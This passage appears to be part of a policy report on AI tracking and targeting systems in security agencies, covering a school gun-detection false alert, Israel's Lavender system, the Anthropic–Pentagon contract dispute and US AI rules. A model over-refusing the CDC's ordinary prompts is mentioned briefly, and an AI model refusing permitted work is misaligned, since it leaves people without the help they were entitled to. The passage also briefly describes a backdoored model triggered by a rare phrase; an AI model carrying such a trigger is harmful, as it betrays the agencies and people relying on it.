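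There is little public evidence on how often these tools are wrong. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* describes documents showing that DHS conditionally approved face recognition tools despite questions about whether they had been adequately tested. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that GAO found the required information in the department's AI inventory, but that the entries include little about how enforcement tools perform. The DHS Office of Inspector General announced an audit in February 2026, but its title concerns the security of biometric data, not the accuracy of matches.

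*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give a face app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. An earlier app for local police displayed an instruction either to contact ICE about the person or to let the person go. An officer who sees only that instruction can't tell a strong match from a weak one, so the instruction in effect determines which step on the ladder the officer takes.

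### An alert that its reviewers had cancelled

On 20 October 2025 police pointed guns at a 16-year-old pupil outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. Omnilert, the gun-detection software that runs on the school's cameras, had flagged him when he was holding a bag of crisps.

The human review worked. Omnilert sent its alert at 7:04 p.m., and trained safety staff checked the image and cancelled the alert within two minutes, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the district's rules, the cancellation should have ended the matter. But the school's principal had also received the alert, for information only, and was enlarging the image on a phone when staff cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.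 The first patrol arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal had passed the alert on without knowing that three reviewers had rejected it, according to The Baltimore Banner. The newspaper also reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts Omnilert had sent the district since 2023 required a call to the police, so an alert alone was weak evidence of a gun. Officers still arrived with guns drawn, though their body cameras recorded them second-guessing the alert, as WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports. The missing check was a call to the safety office. The principal tried to reach that office, and the school's officer or the precinct could also have called it before sending a patrol.

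Maryland's inspector general for education recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts (15 did in this case), make everyone use the app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. These changes are sensible, but a stronger reform would let only the safety office send an Omnilert alert to the police and have a cancellation replace the original image on every phone.

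The inspector general also found that the software had shown no bias, because it responds to objects and movement and does not use race. That describes the software's design but doesn't show that its error rates are equal across racial groups. The boy is black, and his grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils. Answering him would require data on how often the software flags each group and how staff respond to those alerts.

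### Lavender and the strikes on Iran

In war an alert can lead directly to a lethal strike. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that reviews took about 20 seconds and served mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, and that early in the war it accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

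The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the earlier claim about reviews lasting only seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. But the same investigation reported that the army had previously required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. If so, the correction shifts responsibility from hurried analysts to the commanders who lowered the standard, but does little to show that the standard was high enough.

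The length of a review matters less than the evidence it adds. If the reported error rate applied to Lavender's whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is a man would catch cases where a woman was using a militant's phone, but it would clear none of the men Lavender had wrongly marked. An analyst could also spend an hour on the records Lavender had already used and gain no independent evidence.

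Even a correct identification doesn't settle whether to strike. The harm-based rule for setting alert thresholds counts only the harm from wrong alerts, but a strike on a militant at home can kill his family when the alert is right. Commanders therefore need current evidence about who is in the building, which a score for one person doesn't provide.

US forces used Maven to speed up their targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, and The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) mentions that the Pentagon also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. This evidence shows that AI had a part in the campaign, but not that an AI error caused any particular strike. A missile can also hit the wrong building because of an old map, a mistaken informant or a fault in the missile. To establish whether an AI error caused a disputed strike, an inquiry would need to find out what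 the software showed about that place, what people checked, and what the commander knew when approving the attack.

### When waiting could be fatal

The strongest argument for acting on weak evidence is that corroboration takes time. If a man at a railway station may be carrying a bomb, it may explode while officers wait for a second source. A rule that always required independent evidence before a detention would be wrong in this case, even if it were right for nearly every other alert.

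How weak the evidence can be depends on how dangerous the delay is. As before, let p be the probability that the person is a threat, C_f the cost of acting against a harmless person and C_m the cost of missing a threat. Let d be the chance that a real threat attacks or escapes while officers check. If the check would settle the question, waiting has an expected cost of p × d × C_m, and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f. Officers should act at once only if:

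p > C_f / (C_f + d × C_m)

Suppose again that missing a threat is 100 times as bad as detaining a harmless person:

| Chance that a real threat attacks or escapes during the check | Probability needed to detain at once |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

The earlier 1 per cent figure for detention therefore applies only when officers have no time to check. When a ten-minute fingerprint check carries little risk, they need far better evidence to skip it.

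A threat can be terrible without being urgent, and officials often confuse severity with urgency. A gunman at a school could kill many people, so C_m was very large at Kenwood. But the principal reported the alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it, and one more phone call would have added perhaps a minute. A false alarm was also more dangerous than the word "detain" suggests, because officers with drawn guns can kill a harmless pupil.

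Agencies can often make it safer to wait for stronger evidence instead of acting on weaker evidence. A school can lock its doors while staff study an image, and an airline can keep a passenger off a plane while officials check a fingerprint. These measures inconvenience people, but the agency can reverse them within minutes.

Sometimes there is no middle option. A Patriot crew warned of a ballistic missile has to fire or risk an impact, and firing can be a fatal mistake, as it was when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Such cases require checks beforehand, through realistic tests, agreed flight routes for friendly aircraft and a written rule about which signals justify firing.

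An agency should also record how its emergency detentions turn out, since officers who expect praise for acting quickly will tend to see danger in every delay. If 200 emergency detentions in a row turn up no threat, the true share of threats among such cases is probably below 1.5 per cent. In the example above, a share that low would not justify skipping the check unless a real threat was more likely than not to attack or escape before officers finished it.

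## Contracting with the company that supplies the system

The supplier controls much of what a tracker does, even if the agency sets its threshold carefully and trains its reviewers well. The supplier chose the cut-offs that discard weak detections before the agency sees a score, and its next update may change what a score of 55 means. The contract largely determines whether the agency can find out about these cut-offs and changes, and what it can do about them.

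Agencies depend even more heavily on the companies that make large language models. In the pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen describes the US government as a leading customer for a technology it didn't design, can't replicate and can't easily give up. An agency also can't inspect a model's billions of internal numbers and work out why it passed over a document. It can only test how the model behaves.

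An agency can also lose the supplier, as the Maven programme lost Google, or the model itself. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Lawfare reported that access returned on 1 July. An agency that relied on either model through Anthropic's commercial service would have lost it for more than two weeks, although Anthropic hadn't wanted to withdraw it.

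How easily a supplier can interfere depends on where the software runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change it overnight or switch it off. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security agencies, once it is on government systems. Nor can it read the Pentagon's prompts. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one. The Pentagon still needs a supplier for that new model.

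### Terms to settle before signing

| Term | What the contract should provide | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | A list of excluded uses, whether the software itself blocks them, and who settles doubtful cases in advance | Staff find out in an emergency that the model refuses their request |
| Updates | Notice of each new version, time to test it, and the right to keep the old one for a fixed period | A new version misses walkers with large bundles, and nobody knows it has changed |
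| Logs | A record, held by the agency, of each search, score and software version | Nobody can reconstruct why officers stopped someone |
| Test access | The right to run independent tests, see scores below the threshold and share the results with auditors | The agency has only the supplier's accuracy figures |
| Data ownership | Agency ownership of its recordings and reviewers' decisions, and no training on them without permission | The supplier trains on the test recordings, so later tests flatter its software |
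| Continuity | Continued service through a dispute, sale or bankruptcy, preferably from a copy on the agency's own systems | A border tower stops detecting people because of an unpaid invoice |
| Exit | Data in a format that rivals can read, help with the move, and deletion of the supplier's copies | The agency renews a poor system because leaving costs too much |

The contract should distinguish limits on use that the customer promises to respect from those the developer has trained into the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to fix the problem. An agency should therefore test whether a model refuses prompts from the agency's own work before relying on it.

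The right to keep an old version needs a time limit, because an agency can keep software for too long, as happened with the 2020 algorithm in the UK's Police National Database. Six months would usually be long enough to test a replacement. The contract should also tie part of the payment to results on planted cases. New York's contract for gunshot detectors used a score that the supplier could improve by sending more false alerts.

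### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute over such terms concerns permitted uses. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

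In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and make it available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address".

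Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that national security depends on it.

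Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the designation. He also said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

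The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the company's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a good reason to object, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to grant an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting cases, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

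### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended Anthropic's designation under that law in March and ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August.

By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin found no basis for suspecting this. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

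The other case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

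On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the majority had found "ample support" for the Pentagon's assessment of the risk, while the company warns in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

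A poisoned update is a reasonable worry with any supplier. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase, and ordinary tests would probably miss this. The Pentagon could argue that a company in open conflict with its customer has more reason to try. But better testing of new versions would reduce the risk from every supplier, while excluding one company would leave the risk from the others unchanged.

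The Pentagon took longer than planned to stop using Anthropic's products. In March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove them, a period that would have ended in early September. On 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's ruling in March may have slowed the move. But few agencies have the Pentagon's money or its choice of suppliers, so a contract that allows 30 days for exit is probably unrealistic.

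### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. The order doesn't set out the terms of the deal, but Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI services contract, so suppliers that signed afterwards presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form.

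A safety layer that blocks a forbidden use could protect people better than a contractual promise such as Anthropic's limits, which depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. But the layer could do nothing if the customer can switch it off or if it can't recognise the use. A model asked to summarise 500 people's messages may be unable to tell whether they are foreign agents or American protesters. The contract should therefore specify what the layer blocks, who can change it and how the agency will test it.

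Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Four technology trade associations also filed in support of Anthropic.

### The June 2026 memorandum

A White House memorandum of 5 June turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

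The rule covers what a supplier is able to do, even if it never does it. For example, a company that sends updates to a border tower over the internet could degrade the tower's detector, and it would still be able to after promising in writing not to. The agency would have to test each update and install the tested copy itself. A supplier that found a serious fault could then no longer fix it the same day, so the contract should set a deadline, perhaps 48 hours, for the agency to approve or reject an urgent repair.

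Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers companies working as subcontractors. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, such as for testing or an urgent operation. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a pattern, provide for a company hearing or specify whether an agency can renew a waiver.

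It is also unclear whether a supplier commits misconduct by limiting use. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination rule as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But section 2(c) refers to the capability to "prevent use of" a system, which may mean only technical control. If so, Claude Gov already complied, since Anthropic couldn't switch it off. Under the broader interpretation, a supplier that keeps asking for a list of forbidden uses risks losing its contracts. An agency should tell bidders which interpretation it applies, or cautious companies will stop mentioning uses for which their software is unsafe.

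### Who should set the limits

The case for letting the government set the limits is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument is persuasive against a supplier that wants to approve operations one at a time, but weaker against limits that both sides can read before they sign, because the agency can plan around them or buy from someone else. But if only three or four companies make models good enough for the job, a limit they all adopted would amount to national policy that nobody had voted for.

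Suppliers know things that the government doesn't, especially about how their models fail. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly a claim about reliability, which the Pentagon could test, and good enough results should settle it. But its objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude did the work perfectly. A company is entitled to refuse such work, but its refusal gives the public little protection. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon replaced it within months.

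A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" protects people only as much as the law does. If agencies are right that they can buy location records without a warrant, such a contract would also let them use a model to turn those records into a file on each American. The government's lawyers usually interpret these rules in secret, so the supplier may never learn which uses it has agreed to.

Courts can correct an abuse only when someone brings a case, and secret surveillance seldom leads to one. The Anthropic litigation was about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither court had to decide how far AI surveillance of Americans may go.

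Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits. That seems right for surveillance, because a statute would bind every agency, whichever company supplied the model. However, Congress is slow and may struggle to learn what needs regulating. Crowell & Moring report that a presidential order of 20 November requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their executive branch work, and to withhold communications that officials judge to be privileged. Until Congress acts, an agency can write its own limits into the tasking and the contract, where auditors can check them. A supplier should be free to disclose known failures and to decline work, but not to withdraw support in the middle of an operation.

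### One supplier or several

The memorandum criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to quickly bring in the best models from several companies. Horowitz, in the essays with Nguyen, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Excluding Anthropic leaves an agency that wants more suppliers with fewer good ones to choose from.

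A second supplier reduces the risk of an interruption, but by less if the same problem can stop both suppliers. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of each supplier's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company that hosts both, they will be down at once for about 18 hours. Two products built on the same underlying model have even more causes of failure in common, so an agency should ask each bidder what its system depends on.

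More suppliers also mean more testing. If each supplier releases four versions a year and the agency runs 384 planted cases on each version, enough to measure a miss rate of around 10 per cent, it has 1,536 results a year to check with one supplier and 4,608 with three. For a camera tower the extra work is modest, because the agency can film 384 walks once and run the recordings through every supplier's software. This is harder when the supplier also provides the sensors. Each network of gunshot detectors, for example, needs its own test shots. The agency also has to set thresholds separately for each system, and reviewers have to learn each system's typical mistakes.

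For most agencies, the best compromise is probably one main supplier and one tested standby. The agency should run the standby on a sample of cases every month, since a standby that nobody has tried gives little protection. A small police force that can't afford a standby should at least practise working without its tracker, so officers still know how to watch the cameras themselves when the software stops.

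## Applying the rules written for AI in security agencies

When a contract allows "all lawful uses", the law sets the limits, and no single law covers every tracker. In the United States, the rules depend mainly on the kind of computer system involved. A *national security system* is a government system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work, and its AI rules differ from those for other federal systems. In the European Union, the rules depend mainly on what the AI is used for, and in the United Kingdom, mainly on which body is doing the watching. One office can therefore have many duties when it uses face matching software, while another office using the same software has very few.

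### The 2024 framework and the memorandum that replaced it

In the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, President Biden told security agencies to adopt AI while protecting safety, privacy and civil rights. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

The framework prohibited nine uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an immigrant's status. Other prohibitions were conditional. An agency could issue an intelligence report based only on AI output if it warned readers, and could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw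 the estimates.

A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt only with safeguards. It included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their safety or liberty. A program like SKYNET would probably have counted as high-impact if its scores influenced such decisions.

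Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives and that the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It also had to test the system in a realistic setting, check whether error rates differed between groups, train the operators and guard against automation bias. A careful agency would do nearly the same without the rules.

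The word "solely" or "unlawfully" narrowed several of the prohibitions. A tracker that flagged people who had attended a protest and also bought a one-way ticket would not have flagged them solely for protesting. Each agency's chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. The framework gave federal employees a way to appeal AI decisions that affected them, but gave none to travellers whom a tracker had wrongly flagged.

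President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum has four pillars. *Adoption* means getting the best models to staff quickly, and *adaptation* means fitting commercial products to security work. *Assurance* covers testing and control over suppliers. *Accountability* makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

| Subject | October 2024 framework | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
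|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine specific uses | Censorship, "ideological bias", and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Uses needing extra care | A list of high-impact uses, which agencies could extend | No list |
| Assessment before use | A written comparison of benefits, risks and alternatives | None specified |
| Testing | In realistic conditions, with an independent evaluation where practicable | Required, with standard methods to follow |
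| Unequal errors | A check for large differences between demographic groups | Not mentioned |
| Training | Instruction on the particular tool and its likely failures | A common AI curriculum for relevant staff |
| Monitoring | Regular tests, and a yearly inventory of high-impact uses | A yearly review of agency policies, with reporting rules left to a later document |
| Waivers of safeguards | Up to a year, renewable, with yearly public totals | None specified |
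| Responsibility | Chief AI officers, and named human accountability for decisions | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

### Whether the safeguards are gone

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 promises to respect rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to do so. The table mostly supports this objection. Under the framework, an official who wanted to deploy the traveller tracker would have had to write down why it was better than the alternatives and how it might fail. NSPM-11 makes the official's superiors responsible for lawful use, but its public text doesn't require such a written assessment.

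EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional rights and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. Section 702's protections for Americans, for example, also cover permanent residents. The memorandum's wording can't change those laws, and it says that agencies must apply it consistently with them. But officials who write guidance from the memorandum could give noncitizens less attention than the law requires.

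The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes NSM-25 as outdated and says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". The fact sheet also calls civil liberties "non-negotiable". There is little public evidence on whether the framework delayed useful systems or prevented harmful ones. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until 22 April 2025, so the full set of safeguards was required for little more than a year before the White House repealed it.

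Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy under Biden, sees more continuity than change between the two presidents' documents. In the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, he notes that both keep humans responsible for what AI does, a principle that experts from both parties have long supported. He is less sure that the administration will follow it, and thinks a promise of accountability is less credible from a White House that has spent months acting as if executive power had no limits.

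Horowitz and EPIC are mostly discussing different things. The principle of human responsibility has survived, but the public list of steps for carrying it out has not. The steps matter more for someone deploying a tracker, because two agencies can both accept responsibility and still test their systems to very different standards. The administration's other instructions also favour speed. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

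### The documents due in September

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. The budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy for governing AI in these systems. The Pentagon had until the same date to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. A classified annex was also due. Neither the governance policy nor a revised directive appears to be public as of early December.

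The missing governance policy could settle much of the argument between EPIC and the White House. The memorandum requires the policy to be as consistent "as appropriate" with OMB memorandum M-25-21, the budget office's AI rules for civilian systems. Those rules require impact assessments and testing, so a policy that followed them closely would restore several of the framework's safeguards, though one that made broad use of "as appropriate" might restore very few.

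Until the policy appears, an intelligence agency must still obey the Constitution, surveillance law and its own internal rules, but there is no public government-wide list of AI uses that it must avoid or assess. It can keep following the 2024 steps voluntarily. NSPM-11 doesn't forbid this, but it tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to deployment, and a director who wants to deploy quickly might count an independent test as one.

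Congress has given the Pentagon a separate set of duties. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to have a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven, which has more than 100,000 users, would qualify, but a tracker that 40 analysts use to choose surveillance targets would not, even if its mistakes did more harm.

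The department is meanwhile expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new four-star command for drones and robots should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, notes that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation sought for the project, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead.

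### What Directive 3000.09 requires of people

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way, and it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

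The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" also cause confusion. A human "in the loop" is generally someone directly involved in a process, while a human "on the loop" oversees it (DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Under the current text, a commander can meet the standard by studying an area, deciding that an autonomous weapon is suitable and launching it, after which the weapon can select its target.

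The directive does require a demanding review of such weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before the military fields it. A big change to its algorithm, targets or operating environment can require a new review. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator.

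Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. A Patriot battery firing automatically at incoming missiles would probably qualify. Such a battery can still kill people when a target is misidentified, as happened when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

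*Semi-autonomous* weapons are also exempt. These attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a formation of enemy tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it isn't clear whether the drones may search for them one by one or whether the operator's selection no longer applies.

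A tracking error creates the same problem with a single target. Suppose an operator selects one lorry in a convoy, and the tracker swaps its identity with another lorry's as the two pass behind a building. The weapon will attack a vehicle that nobody selected, while its record shows an approved target. The Pentagon's tests of a semi-autonomous weapon should therefore include vehicles crossing paths and gaps in the video, because the operator's selection determines what the weapon attacks only if the tracker stays on the selected vehicle.

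The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though its operator makes the final decision to attack. Changing that practice could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any new hardware. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without approval, but changing a procedure is much easier than building a new drone, so inspectors need to check how units actually use the weapon.

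### Targeting software and the unreleased doctrine

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. Software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders an ordinary missile strike, can fall outside it even if the officer accepts every recommendation. The directive could therefore require two senior reviews for a drone that finds a radar set by itself and none for a program that proposes a thousand buildings as targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions the US strike on an Iranian girls' school that was reportedly on file as a military site because of outdated data. A rule about how a weapon selects targets can't prevent that kind of error.

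CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The policy would then cover the stages where many mistakes begin. But it could also send every map layer and database update to three of the Pentagon's busiest officials, who would soon approve them without reading them. A narrower rule seems better, under which the department would require a review when software proposes specific people or places to attack and leave general mapping tools to ordinary testing.

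The policy has never covered other agencies. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and that the United States has no government-wide policy for autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

The Pentagon has reportedly also changed its *targeting doctrine*, its guidance on how forces choose and attack targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a summary by the software company SoftwareSeni of a Bloomberg report from 25 June 2026, says the department approved a new version in April without announcing it. According to the summary, a commander may now supervise attacks that AI begins and veto them, sometimes within seconds. Previously, a person would have approved each attack first. The department hasn't released the text, so its exact conditions are unknown.

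The difference between approving and vetoing matters most when people are short of time. Suppose software proposes ten attacks a minute, and a commander needs a minute to check who is near each target. The nine attacks the commander can't check in that minute will wait if every attack needs approval, but will go ahead unchecked if attacks proceed unless the commander objects. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a related point at a hearing in Washington in September.

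A defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that Directive 3000.09 has always maintained this. The directive's published policy is less strict than that. The official and the Bloomberg account could both be right if the department counts a commander with a veto as in the loop. Anyone assessing such assurances should therefore ask what happens when the human does nothing.

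Congress has demanded more information about the directive but has not settled what the directive should require. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, notify them within 30 days of waiving it, and report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees may therefore learn of a revision before the public does.

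The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, to decide on launching a nuclear weapon, or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. But the draft doesn't explain what human judgment would involve, so it would put the directive's vaguest phrase into law. The House draft has its own section on updating the policy, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Congress hadn't finished the bill by early December.

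A useful definition of human judgment would state what the human must know. Before authorising an attack, for instance, a commander might have to know what the target is, how old the evidence is and who is nearby. The time this takes would vary, which preserves the flexibility the Pentagon wants, but a commander who knew none of these things could no longer claim to have exercised judgment.

### Federal police and border systems

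Most tracking systems used by federal police and border agencies aren't national security systems, so they fall under M-25-21, a memo the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo remained in effect after the changes of June 2026.

For high-impact uses, such as 35 of DHS's law enforcement tools, M-25-21 requires seven practices: testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way for people to seek a remedy or appeal where appropriate, and consultation with users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to put them in place. Chief AI officers can waive a practice on much the same grounds as under the 2024 framework.

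As of early December 2026, the public rules for an ICE officer's face matching app are more detailed than those for a classified system that labels people as suspected terrorists. The two sets of rules were similar under Biden, so an agency now has more to gain by moving a tracker onto a classified network, at least until the missing governance policy appears. An agency that moves a tracker should carry over its existing assessment and test results, because the people the tracker flags face the same risks.

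The duties also depend on how the agency labels its own system, and the agency can lower that label, as CBP did with its identity tool for travellers. An outside official should review such changes, because the office that wants to use a tool is badly placed to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny.

M-25-21 doesn't bind state or city police. Detroit's limits on face recognition come from a court settlement, and police in another city may be subject to a state law, a local ordinance or no specific rules. The Constitution applies to all of them, but it doesn't specify testing details such as how many faces to use.

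### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

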